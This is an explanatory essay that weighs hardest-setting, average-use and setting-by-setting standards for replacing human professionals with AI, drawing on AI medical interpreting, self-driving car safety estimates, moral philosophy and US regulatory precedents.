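# Judging AI Replacements for Professionals by the Hardest Setting or by Average Use

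## What a standard for replacing a professional has to decide

AI systems now do work that hospitals, pharmacies and taxi firms used to give only to trained people, such as interpreting between a doctor and a patient or driving passengers. Before an organisation lets a system do such work without the professional, someone has to decide how good the system must be and in which cases it must show this. The choice of cases matters because a system can do well in most of them and badly in the few where an error does serious harm. Some people would judge the system by those few cases. Others would add up the harm across all use, or would grant permission separately for each kind of case. Developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time) face the same decision on a larger scale, because a single release can be used at front desks and in operating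 theatres.

St James's Hospital in Dublin faced a version of this choice in July 2026. It had booked interpreters 9,382 times in the previous year, mostly in person and mostly for less than an hour (Mc Donagh, 2026, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times last year*). The hospital wanted software for when staff urgently need to make themselves understood, and for short appointments with quick questions about a patient's medical history. If the software does well at both, and at the front desk too, may a surgeon use it to obtain consent for an operation?

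Haynes (2026), in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, a report for the California Health Care Foundation, sketched a framework that divides interpreting by task. It reserves surgical consent for a human interpreter and lets AI alone handle appointment scheduling and questions such as "Where is radiology?". Monash Health, an Australian hospital network, is trying out a single tool across consultations, inpatient care and other interactions, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*. Emerson (2026), in the newspaper column *Lost in translation*, argues that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places.

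### The terms

*Substitution* means letting an AI system do a task without the professional who would otherwise do it, while assistance keeps the professional involved. At Children's Hospital Los Angeles, software drafts Spanish discharge summaries and interpreters correct and finalise them. Haynes reports that this has cut the work from about two hours per discharge to between five and ten minutes. Sending the same drafts to families without an interpreter's review would be substitution.

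A *setting* is a recognisable kind of situation in which someone does the task, defined by who is affected, what is at stake, and whether anyone else could catch an error. The boundaries between settings can be hard to draw. Deeana Jang, a civil rights attorney whom Haynes interviewed, said that US federal rules require a human in the loop but don't clearly define a "critical" conversation, so each health system sets its own definition. A conversation can also move from one setting to another. Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, imagines a routine outpatient visit in which a patient describes chest tightness with an idiom. The software translates it as "discomfort" rather than "pressure", and the doctor puts off further tests. The visit becomes critical when the patient describes the symptom, but nothing in the software's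 output shows the change.

A *downstream check* is a later person or step able to notice and correct the system's error before it does harm. Written translation can have one, because a translator can read a leaflet before it goes out. Haynes and the review *Beyond translation* both point out that live conversation leaves no time for this. A later step is also not always a check. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports a test of two AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note, on simulated visits containing 20 interpreter errors. One scribe copied 11 of the errors into the note and the other copied 12. They copied 8 and 10, respectively, of the 10 errors in rendering the patient's words, but only 3 and 2 of the errors in rendering the clinician's. The sample is small. A plausible reason for the difference is that the scribes could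 hear the clinician's original English but depended on the interpreter for the patient's words, as does a doctor who does not speak the patient's language.

*Operating limits* are the stated conditions under which a system may work alone. Engineers of self-driving vehicles call them the "operational design domain" and might list types of road, speeds and weather. A hospital might list languages and types of appointment, and require a human interpreter on call. The Monash trial starts with ten languages, which limits who can use the tool but does little to restrict what they may use it for.

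The *baseline* is what would happen without the AI system. It may be a professional, an untrained helper or nobody. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* cites research in which untrained staff and relatives made clinically significant errors more often than professional interpreters did. Lopez Vera asks only whether AI should become an acceptable substitute for qualified interpreters in routine care, and deliberately leaves aside whether it is better than no interpreter. Someone could therefore agree with Lopez Vera's answer and still favour AI interpreting at three in the morning when no interpreter is available.

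These terms are enough to state the three standards.

- Under the *hardest-setting standard*, an organisation may substitute AI only if the system is good enough in the highest-stakes setting with the most vulnerable people. Failure there rules it out everywhere.
- Under the *average-use standard*, an organisation may substitute AI if total harm across all actual use is lower with the system than without it.
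- Under the *setting-by-setting standard*, an organisation may substitute AI only in those settings where the system has passed. The rest stay closed to it.

American health law already takes a partly setting-by-setting approach, but only for text. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access, when accuracy is essential, or when the language is complex, non-literal or technical. For other documents, the HHS Office for Civil Rights asks only that patients be warned about possible errors, according to its letter *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024). The rule makes no such distinction for speech, and a hospital must offer a qualified interpreter wherever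 the law requires interpreting. Haynes takes the office's letter to bar AI from replacing interpreters in clinical, legal and consent-related contexts while leaving room for administrative uses. That reading goes further than the letter, which defines machine translation as text-based.

### Compared with whom, and where

A standard that asks a system to be "good enough" has to say whom the system must match. People often confuse this with the question of where the comparison takes place, and British law on self-driving vehicles helps to separate the two. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for a statement of safety principles, and the government published a draft for consultation in June 2026 as *Automated vehicles* (2026). The Act sets two aims for the principles, both described in the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).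 Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Great Britain should be better with the vehicles than without them.

The phrase "careful and competent" specifies which human driver to compare a vehicle with. An average over all drivers includes the tired and the drunk, so a vehicle could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. The government's press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), therefore sets the bar above the average human driver but below the best one. However, the phrase doesn't specify the setting for the comparison. A vehicle might match a careful and competent driver over a year of mixed journeys but do worse than that driver outside a school at dusk. The aim of better road safety overall is similar to the average-use standard because it concerns the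 total across all journeys.

A hospital also has to decide which interpreter to compare the software with, and on which work. It could compare the software with an average interpreter during surgical consent, or with its best interpreter across a year of bookings. The second test may be easier to pass, even though it uses the better interpreter. Either choice sets a standard for the software, which is different from the baseline of what patients would actually have without it. On a given night, a competent interpreter may not have been available.

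### Three senses of "hardest"

A setting can be the hardest because the task is most technically difficult there, because the stakes are highest, or because the people are the most vulnerable, meaning least able to notice an error, contest it or recover from it. We use "hardest" for all three because they often, but not always, occur together.

In the first of three imagined encounters, a Spanish-speaking engineer, healthy apart from a hernia, is consenting to surgery. The stakes are high, but Spanish is one of the languages software handles best. In the second, a speaker of Khmu, one of the rare languages that Contra Costa Health in California has to cover, asks the way to radiology. The translation is difficult, but a mistake means only ten minutes in the wrong corridor. In the third, a Spanish-speaking patient with dementia, who is alone, is confirming the time of an appointment. The exchange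 is easy and fairly trivial, but the patient would never spot a mistake.

Technical difficulty can change while the stakes stay broadly the same. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, professional translators scored 148 sections of hospital discharge instructions in each language without knowing whether a person or an AI system had translated them. In Spanish, 7% of sections had clinically impactful errors in both versions. In Somali, 92% of the AI translations had such errors, compared with 13% of the professional ones. The stakes were broadly the same in both languages because the documents were of the same kind. Newer systems may have narrowed the Somali gap, but a hospital that had tested only in Spanish would not have detected it.

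The hardest-setting standard is defined above by stakes and vulnerability, but Emerson's inference also requires the setting to be technically difficult. An emergency department is a high-stakes place, yet much of the talk there may be short questions about pain, allergies and medicines. Success with those would be weak evidence that an AI could handle a long conversation about end-of-life care, or the same questions in Somali.

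### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A hospital's encounters with patients who need an interpreter fall into two settings, and the hospital knows the rate of harm in each.

| Setting | Share of encounters | Harms per 1,000 with human interpreters | Harms per 1,000 with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 2 | 1 |
| Critical | 10% | 5 | 10 |

Weighting each rate by its share of encounters gives the total harm per 1,000 encounters under each policy:

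- humans only: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3
- AI everywhere: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9
- AI in routine encounters, humans in critical ones: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

The average-use standard allows the software everywhere, because its average harm, 1.9, is lower than the professionals' 2.3. The hardest-setting standard rules it out everywhere, because the software doubles the harm in critical encounters. The setting-by-setting standard allows it only in routine encounters.

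The average-use verdict depends on the mix of encounters. AI prevents one harm per 1,000 routine encounters and adds five per 1,000 critical ones, so it lowers the total only if fewer than a sixth of encounters are critical. In a trauma unit where a fifth are critical, humans alone would produce 2.6 harms per 1,000 encounters and AI everywhere would produce 2.8, so the same software would fail the average-use standard. The verdict also depends on which humans the software is compared with. If the hospital compared it with its best interpreter, and that person's rate in routine encounters were 0.8 per 1,000, the software would fail in both settings.

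On these figures the split policy looks best, and defenders of average use can fairly say that their standard permits it. That standard tests whether a policy is better than having no AI, and both 1.9 and 1.4 pass. The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether a real hospital can reach 1.4. Defenders of the hardest-setting standard have more to explain, because they reject a policy that would prevent 0.9 harms per 1,000 encounters. They could reply that the totals count every harm equally, although a botched consent may be far worse than a missed appointment.

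### What the choice turns on

Four facts about the world, none of them in the table, do most to settle which standard a hospital should adopt.

One question is whether a professional is actually available. The human column is based on having an interpreter in every encounter. Contra Costa Health has 11 full-time interpreters, and a staff member told Haynes that some emergency and maternity patients spoke languages the hospital could not cover, even with a backup telephone service. The human rate of 5 per 1,000 doesn't apply to those patients, and software with a rate of 10 per 1,000 might be an improvement for them.

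Another question is whether staff will use the system only in the settings the hospital approved. *Leakage* is the use of a system in settings for which it has no permission, whether through error, habit or a gradual widening of the permission itself. The total of 1.4 holds only if staff put the device away and call an interpreter every time a conversation turns critical, even when this happens without warning.

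An average can also hide people who do worse with AI. If 95% of a hospital's discharge instructions were in Spanish and 5% in Somali, the error rates above would give an overall figure of about 11% for AI against 7% for professionals. That seemingly modest gap would hide a Somali-speaking minority for whom nearly every section contained a clinically impactful error. A *group floor* guards against this by adding to the average-use standard a condition that no identifiable group may end up worse off. How well it protects people depends on what counts as a group. In the earlier invented example, the same patient may do better at the front desk and worse at the consent form, whereas a Somali speaker does worse every time.

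Last, a standard has to decide whether anyone can test the hard setting. At the invented rates, a hospital using only human interpreters would see one critical harm in every 2,000 encounters, so even a busy hospital would need a long time to get a reliable figure. To measure the software's rate at surgical consent, the hospital would have to either let it interpret real consent discussions or trust a simulation.

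## The case for judging by the hardest setting

People who would judge an AI interpreter by its hardest work tend to start from a single conversation, such as one where a patient agrees to surgery or a court hearing where a parent may lose a child. They argue that if nobody can rely on the software there, it should not replace the interpreter.

In *JMIR AI*, Lopez Vera objects to AI as a routine replacement for qualified interpreters because it would "normalize a lower standard of care" for patients who prefer a language other than English. Hospital staff who rely on a patient's cousin to interpret know that the arrangement is inadequate, but they may stop noticing the inadequacy if software becomes routine. She doesn't treat routine care as safe either, since her patient with chest tightness had come for an ordinary outpatient visit. But she doesn't call for a ban. She would accept AI as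 an aid when no interpreter is available, and would cautiously explore its use for standardised materials and in widely spoken languages. Her article is an opinion piece with no new data, so it depends on its reasoning and the studies it cites.

The American Translators Association, which represents over 6,000 language professionals, accepts AI for low-stakes tasks such as making reservations while travelling, but wants human experts wherever someone's well-being or livelihood is at stake. It defines those high-stakes settings very broadly. The *ATA Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, which its board approved in May 2025, concludes that the risk of AI mistranslation is unacceptable in healthcare, law, finance or the public sector. By that standard, a question about hospital parking would need a human expert, just as consent to surgery would.

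Civil liberties lawyers have made a similar argument about courts. A 2025 Wisconsin bill would have let judges use AI interpreters in civil, criminal and some municipal cases. The American Civil Liberties Union of Wisconsin opposed the whole bill. Its *AB 292/SB 295* (2025) gives criminal trials, the ending of parental rights and commitment to a psychiatric hospital as examples, but doesn't discuss whether AI might be good enough for a parking fine. A broader bill failed in the state Senate in March 2026, according to the translators' update *ATA Advocacy Hard at Work*.

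### Whose losses count for most

The moral argument begins with the fact that the main benefits and the serious losses fall on different people. When a hospital replaces its interpreters with AI, it saves money, and patients with simple errands wait less. Patients in critical conversations bear the serious losses, and they gain little from a quicker answer at the front desk.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He concluded that they would accept only those inequalities that most benefited the least advantaged. By that reasoning, small gains to many comfortable patients cannot justify a loss to the worst off. But Rawls meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, and a hospital's choice of software is at most a small part of those. The economist John Harsanyi also thought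 the principle far too cautious.

T. M. Scanlon's argument applies more easily to single decisions. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if every set of principles permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To judge whether a rejection is reasonable, we compare individual people's complaints without adding them up. Scanlon imagines a man trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for a vast audience. No single viewer's disappointment is nearly as serious as his pain, so the rescuers should cut the broadcast, however many people are watching. Similarly, a patient who loses the wrong organ after a mistranslated consent discussion has a stronger complaint than anyone who waited longer at reception.

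The result depends on whether we assess the complaint before or after we know which encounter the patient faces. In the invented example, a patient who may turn up at either the front desk or the consent form faces 1.9 harms per 1,000 encounters if AI is used everywhere and 2.3 if only humans are used. Beforehand, that patient has reason to prefer the AI. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defends judging complaints by people's prospects in advance. A Somali speaker who can expect worse translation at every visit has a complaint either way, so Scanlon's argument is strongest where the same people lose each time.

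Prioritarians do add up benefits and harms, but with weights. Derek Parfit set out the idea in *Equality or Priority?* (1995): a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. In the invented example, let each harm in the critical setting count *w* times as much as a routine one. The weighted totals per 1,000 encounters are then:

- humans only: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5*w* = 1.8 + 0.5*w*
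- AI everywhere: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10*w* = 0.9 + *w*
- AI in routine encounters, humans in critical ones: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5*w* = 0.9 + 0.5*w*

The first two totals are equal when 0.5*w* = 0.9, or *w* = 1.8. Above that weight, AI everywhere is worse than humans only. This threshold is low, since few people would treat a botched consent as less than twice as bad as a missed appointment, even before giving extra weight to the patient's vulnerability. If a botched consent counts ten times as much as a missed appointment, humans only scores 6.8 and AI everywhere scores 10.9.

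However, the split policy beats the humans-only policy by 0.9 at every weight. Rawls's and Scanlon's arguments don't rule it out either, because a patient consenting to surgery loses nothing when software directs somebody else to radiology. These arguments justify keeping AI out of critical conversations. To bar it from the front desk as well, defenders of the hardest-setting standard need to explain why failure in one setting should count against AI in another.

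### Why failure in one setting might count in the others

One reason is that the people most exposed to an error are often the least able to notice it or to refuse the service. When a patient speaks no English, neither the patient nor the doctor can check the translation. The American Translators Association imagines a case in which a child is abused at a daycare facility and the only witness speaks Zapotec, an Indigenous language of Mexico. If the software garbles the testimony, nobody else in the room can tell. Lopez Vera calls part of this problem the "confidence illusion", because software's wrong translations sound as confident as its right ones, whereas an interpreter can voice doubt or ask what the speaker meant. Refusing the software is also difficult for someone held in a psychiatric ward, who can't try another hospital, and for a new arrival, who may not know that the law provides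 for an interpreter.

If a hospital permits the software and relies on complaints to find errors, it will hear least from the patients who fare worst. A rule that keeps the software out altogether doesn't depend on anyone noticing an error.

Part of this argument also applies to people, since nobody in that courtroom could check a human Zapotec interpreter either. The court relies instead on the interpreter's training and duty to speak up when unsure. Developers can also use current language models to build tools that prompt users to explain an idiom, so Lopez Vera's point that translation models are not designed to detect their own likely failures may become less true. A hospital would still need to find out whether such a tool does this at the right moments.

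Requiring a pass in the hardest setting also forces somebody to collect evidence that would otherwise be missing. Translation software learns from recorded speech and text, and Lopez Vera notes that it performs worst in languages with little of either, whose speakers often depend most on language services. The gap between Spanish and Somali discharge instructions fits that pattern. Scarce data also makes the failure harder to find, because a developer with few Somali recordings for training has few for testing, and a hospital may struggle to find qualified people to mark the results.

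Difficulty and vulnerability overlap only loosely, as the case of the Spanish-speaking patient with dementia showed. Success in the hardest setting is also better evidence about easier settings than failure is. Software that can handle a consent discussion in Somali can probably book an appointment in Spanish, which is the kind of inference Emerson draws from emergency departments, but it may still be excellent in Spanish if it fails in Somali. Scarce data is therefore a strong reason to test software in the hardest setting, but a much weaker reason to bar it everywhere if it fails there.

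The last argument compares the software with a licensed professional. A hospital books an interpreter without knowing what the patient will say. If a follow-up about blood pressure turns into a disclosure of violence at home, the interpreter carries on, because the licence covers the whole job. Software that can do only the easy part of the job replaces the interpreter only for that part, and someone else has to notice when to switch to a human. On this view, a system should have to show competence across the same range as the person it replaces.

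Professional licences don't fully guarantee competence in the hardest settings. A licensed doctor may not perform heart surgery until a hospital grants separate permission, interpreters can hold different credentials for courts and for medicine, and no examination covers every hard case. But professionals have a duty to recognise the limits of their competence and stop when they reach them, and licensing is safe partly because of that duty. Software that reliably called for a human whenever a conversation went beyond its competence would answer much of the argument, even if it couldn't do the hardest work itself. A hospital could check that the software does this only by testing it on conversations that do turn critical.

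### Two laws written for the most sensitive people

American law already sets some limits for everyone based on the people a hazard hurts most easily. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air-quality standards that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024) quotes a 1970 Senate report explaining that a standard should protect the health of any sensitive group in the population. An EPA overview (2024) lists children, older adults and people with asthma or heart problems among these groups.

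The 2024 rule cut the annual limit for fine particles, or soot, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. EPA looked at the main American studies linking long-term exposure to illness and death. The lowest average concentration in any of them was 9.3, and the agency set its limit just below that. It could not weigh the cost of compliance, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that the Act forbids this. Under a new administration, EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the rule, partly for ignoring costs. The court refused in June 2026, in *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

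Pesticide law specifies the size of the extra protection. EPA usually sets a safe dose by dividing the highest dose that did no harm in animal studies by 100. This combines a factor of ten because people may be more sensitive than animals and another factor of ten because some people are more sensitive than others. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 added a further tenfold margin for infants and children, to allow for possible harm before and after birth and for gaps in the data. If 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day did no harm in animals, the added margin lowers the safe dose from 0.1 to 0.01 milligrams per kilogram a day. EPA may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it will be safe for infants and children, and in practice it has often reduced or removed the extra factor.

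Both laws deal with things that regulators can't easily divide. A child with asthma breathes the same city air as a marathon runner, and a shop can't sell apples with one residue limit for adults and another for toddlers. A single limit has to protect everyone, so regulators set it for the most sensitive group. Hospitals can more easily divide interpreting by setting, at least on paper. Barring software, unlike cutting soot, also removes a service that some patients may need. The air-quality precedent therefore supports the hardest-setting standard only to the extent that hospitals can't keep the settings apart in practice.

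The pesticide rule makes protection the default and requires data from anyone who wants less of it. That approach carries over more easily. A hospital could treat software as unsafe to use in Somali until somebody has tested it in Somali.

### Three objections

Somebody can always imagine a harder case. Software that handles consent in Somali might fail with a Somali patient who has psychosis, and if it handles that, an opponent can propose a patient who also speaks too quietly to be heard clearly. No system or human could ever pass a test that required handling every harder case someone could imagine.

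The Clean Air Act avoids this problem. Under the 1970 report, regulators should consider "a representative sample of persons comprising the sensitive group", rather than one exceptionally fragile individual, and the courts have held that the Act does not require zero risk. A hospital could similarly choose a kind of encounter that recurs in its records, such as surgical consent in its ten most requested languages, and compare the software with professional interpreters on that work. Cases that the interpreters also get wrong would not count against the software. This approach still requires judgement. Most of EPA's scientific advisers wanted a soot limit between 8 and 10 micrograms and a minority preferred 10 to 11, but they were at least disagreeing about a specific number.

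A more serious difficulty is that refusing AI everywhere can leave everyone worse off, including the vulnerable. In the invented example, frail patients at the front desk suffer some of the harms that the split policy would prevent. Parfit called this kind of complaint, which he raised against some forms of egalitarianism, the "levelling down" objection. The objection is that a policy takes something from some people and gives nothing to anyone else.

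Defenders can reply that staff won't follow the split policy in practice. If critical harms are weighted at *w*, the policy loses its advantage over using only humans once staff use the software in more than 1.8/*w* of critical encounters despite the rule. That threshold is 18% at a weight of ten and 60% at a weight of three. Defenders therefore need evidence that permissions widen in practice, and the history of pharmacy automation provides some.

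They can also argue that short, simple bookings help pay for interpreters who are then on hand when something goes wrong. If software takes those bookings, fewer interpreters may be left for surgical consent, so using software at the front desk could harm surgical patients. That is one way Lopez Vera's worry about a lower standard of care could come true. The effect is plausible, but neither she nor the American Translators Association measures it, and a hospital could use its savings to keep interpreters on call. Neither reply helps patients who would have had no interpreter anyway.

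The third objection is that interpreters have money at stake. They know better than most people what can go wrong in their work, but they also lose income if software replaces them, and they can always describe the next case as too hard for a machine. The translators' newsletter *ATA Advocacy at Work* (August 2026) asks members to support a federal ban on replacing interpreters with AI, and reports on campaigns to raise court interpreters' pay in North Carolina and to stop a cap on their rates in California.

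An interest in the outcome doesn't make the argument wrong, and people who don't earn their living from interpreting make it too, including the ACLU of Wisconsin. In CRLA's *Advocates call on CA Judicial Council to suspend automated translations* (2026), legal advocates and community leaders say that machine translation is denying people meaningful access to justice in California's courts. A better safeguard than guessing at motives is for the standard's defenders to say in advance what result would change their minds, and for someone with no stake in the result to run the test. The translators' association names no error rate that would satisfy it. That may be self-interest, or some opponents of AI interpreting may not think the matter depends on error rates.

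### A right to a human, whatever the test results

The hardest-setting standard rules out an AI system only if the system fails in that setting. Emerson can use the standard in favour of AI because a system that passes may work everywhere. Some opponents hold a stronger view, that certain people have a right to a human interpreter however well the software performs. The two positions lead to the same policy as long as the software fails, so people easily confuse them.

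The reasons people give can show which view they hold. According to the American Translators Association, the National Center for State Courts, an American body that trains judges and court staff, advises against replacing interpreters in court proceedings because of the risk of error. In its standards, the American Bar Association calls machine translation unacceptably unreliable "in its current format". Both objections would no longer apply if the software became reliable enough.

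The *Language Access for All Act of 2026*, a bill three U.S. senators introduced in July 2026, would come close to making the stronger view law for federal agencies. It would bar agencies from fully replacing their qualified language services with AI and require a qualified human to verify any use of AI translation. Agencies would have to publish their systems' error rates every year, but the ban would apply however low those rates were.

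A defender of the right might say that someone who could go to prison because of how one sentence is translated deserves a person who will answer for the translation. The translators' association raises the same concern when it asks who would be responsible for a wrongful conviction, since the vendor will have disclaimed liability. The ACLU of Wisconsin points to the interpreters' code of ethics. But a legislature could make vendors or courts liable without requiring a human interpreter, so accountability alone doesn't establish the right. The defender must also argue that being heard by another person has value apart from accuracy.

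That is a claim about what we owe people, and trials of software can't settle it. It also supports a right to a human better than a ban on the machine, because people can decline to use a right. For example, in a small language community the only available interpreter may be a neighbour, and a woman describing abuse might prefer the machine.

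## The case for judging by average use

Keeping an AI system out of a hospital looks cautious because it prevents the harm the system would have done, but it also allows the harm the system would have prevented. For every 10,000 patients at the invented hospital, using AI everywhere would spare nine from harm in routine encounters and harm five more in critical ones. A manager who refuses the software therefore protects five patients at the expense of nine. The five could have been identified and might have sued, whereas the nine will never learn that software would have got the message right.

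Defenders of average use say that people harmed by delay count as much as people harmed by deployment, so a standard that ignores the harm from delay is not cautious. Mark Rosekind, then head of the American road-safety regulator, made this point about cars in a 2016 speech quoted in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). The year before, 35,200 people had died on American roads, and he asked, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?" Zipper (2026), a critic of the argument, says it implies that rules that hinder self-driving cars are "effectively killing people".

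One reply relies on a distinction that fits this choice badly, between the harm a hospital does when its software errs and the harm it merely fails to prevent when its interpreting service falls short. Most people accept some distinction of this kind, and agree, for example, that a doctor may not kill one patient to save two. But the hospital provides the interpreting either way, so it is choosing which errors its patients will face.

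### Choosing without knowing who you are

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for going by the average. He published it in the 1950s, and Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, defended it against Rawls. A rich man who prefers capitalism because it made him rich is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, Harsanyi argued, he must choose as if he had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. If there are *n* people and *u*₁ to *u*ₙ measure how well each of their lives would go, the value he should expect is

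(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

Harsanyi held that a rational person picks the option with the highest expected value. For someone who does not know which person they will be, the expected value is the average across people, so they should pick the option with the highest average.

If every harm mattered equally, someone who might be any of the invented hospital's patients should therefore prefer AI everywhere to human interpreters alone. However, Harsanyi averaged how much outcomes matter to the people who live through them, so his argument doesn't support a hospital that counts errors without considering how bad each one was. The prioritarians' threshold of 1.8 applies to his argument too. If a botched consent matters to a patient more than 1.8 times as much as a missed appointment, his principle rules out AI everywhere.

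Rawls thought people in this position would choose the option whose worst outcome was least bad, a rule called maximin. Harsanyi objected that maximin lets a tiny risk to one person outweigh any gain to others. He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago, a flight away. Because the plane might crash, someone following maximin would take the dull job, however safe the plane and however good the job in Chicago. In another of his cases, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under Rawls's principle, the doctor would treat the patient with cancer, who is worse off, though the drug would do far more good for the other.

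Rawls objected that people choosing in ignorance have no basis for assigning probabilities. Harsanyi answered that they can't avoid assigning them, since anyone who follows maximin behaves as if the worst outcome were almost certain. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the two men were modelling different moral ideals. Rawls wanted terms that separate people could each accept from one another, while Harsanyi wanted an impersonal view of everyone's interests added together. No theorem about rational choice shows which ideal morality requires.

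The hardest-setting standard differs from maximin because it compares rates of harm in a recurring setting and ignores freak outcomes. But it shares the feature Harsanyi attacked, since it doesn't count gains in other settings. Suppose only one encounter in 10,000 at the hospital were critical. Over a million encounters, using AI for every encounter would prevent about 1,000 routine harms and add, on average, half a critical one, but the software would still fail the standard.

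### The RAND estimate of what waiting costs

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research organisation RAND tried to estimate the harm done by delaying self-driving cars. They compared three rules for when consumers could have the cars. The most permissive rule allowed them on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other two waited until they were 75% or 90% safer.

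The model needs a good deal from its user. According to its documentation, Kalra and Groves's *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), the user supplies the growth in miles driven, the improvement in ordinary cars, the date and extent of the spread of self-driving ones, and their effect on how much people travel. The user also decides how safe the new cars are at first, how fast they improve and whether cars already sold can receive the improvements. The model then estimates annual deaths with and without them. Leaving aside changes in travel, the core of the arithmetic is:

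lives saved in a year = deaths without self-driving cars × share of miles they drive × how much safer they are

About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. At that rate, self-driving cars that are 10% safer and drive 5% of the miles would save 185 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles would save 26,640.

Kalra and Groves ran the model on 500 possible futures. Over 15 years, the permissive rule saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all of them. Over 30 years it did so in every one, and in many cases by more than half a million lives, according to the passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). RAND published two of the futures in detail:

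| | Release when 10% safer | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars reach consumers | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety | About 90% safer than human drivers by 2035 | Nearly perfect at release |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Most of the 520,000-life difference arises because early release starts the cars' slow spread through the national fleet sooner and lets them improve through use. With early release, they drive 80% of miles by 2060 instead of 2070. Very little of the difference comes from the cars being 10% safer in 2020. If developers could improve the cars just as fast with test fleets and simulation, waiting would lead to fewer extra deaths, although it would still delay the spread.

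Assuming that the cars start out safer than people and only get better nearly settles the direction of the long-term result. The model adds an estimate of the size of the loss. It doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve, so the 500 futures show the results of a range of guesses about both.

Events since 2017 fit neither future. Consumers could not buy a driverless car in 2020. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix that year and then added cities one at a time. Turnbull's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) reports that, by the company's own count, its cars now have 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers. This is some evidence that a small release can take a system well past 10% before most people encounter it. It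 doesn't refute the claim about learning, because Waymo was learning on public roads throughout.

Self-driving cars have spread far more slowly than in RAND's early-release scenario. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* puts the American robotaxi fleet at fewer than 4,000, in a country with 285 million registered vehicles. It also cites a forecast that self-driving vehicles will make up 0.5% of the light-vehicle market by 2035. If 4,000 vehicles drove average distances and never crashed, they would prevent about one death every two years. Robotaxis drive more than private cars do, but even at ten times the distance they would prevent only about five deaths a year. At the present scale, delay therefore leads to few additional deaths, unless it also postpones large-scale use.

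More recent estimates depend on the same assumption. The *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard*, by advocates of self-driving cars, estimates how many lives Washington loses by delaying the cars. It assumes they would drive 10% of the city's miles from the first day, while acknowledging that a real service would build up gradually. Starting at 1% would cut the first year's figure to a tenth.

The permissive rule also requires somebody to distinguish a car that is 10% safer than a human driver from one that is 10% more dangerous. Kalra conceded that there was no accepted way to do that before the cars were in wide use. She and Groves also worried that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. They ended their report by suggesting that "a middle ground" might save the most lives, which people who cite it as a case for releasing cars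 that are 10% safer tend to leave out. Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time, which RAND disclosed, and RAND said he had no influence on the work.

### Whether use makes the hard settings safer

The learning argument applies well beyond cars. Rare and difficult cases seldom come up in tests, so developers mostly find them by putting a system to work. When one car misjudges a merging lorry, the company can correct the software in every car, whereas a driving school cannot correct all its former pupils when one of them makes a mistake. On this view, a rule that bars a system until it can handle the hardest setting also prevents developers from getting the experience they need to improve it.

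Wisconsin's proposed law on AI interpreting in courts relied partly on this idea. The bill's Senate sponsor, Chris Kapenga, described it as the first step towards a pilot programme that courts could test and refine, according to GovTech's *Bill Would Allow AI-Assisted Translation in Wis. Courtrooms*. But the argument is weaker for interpreting than for driving, because use produces plenty of speech but very few corrections. A collision leaves a dent and a sensor record, but when software turns a patient's "pressure" into "discomfort", the sentence looks ordinary and nobody notices the error until a bilingual person checks the recording.

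Using a system in easy settings also provides evidence mostly about easy cases. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving safety, told The New Republic that most of Waymo's data came from places with relatively good driving conditions. Similarly, a hospital that uses software for Spanish appointment calls will learn little about how well it handles consent discussions in Somali.

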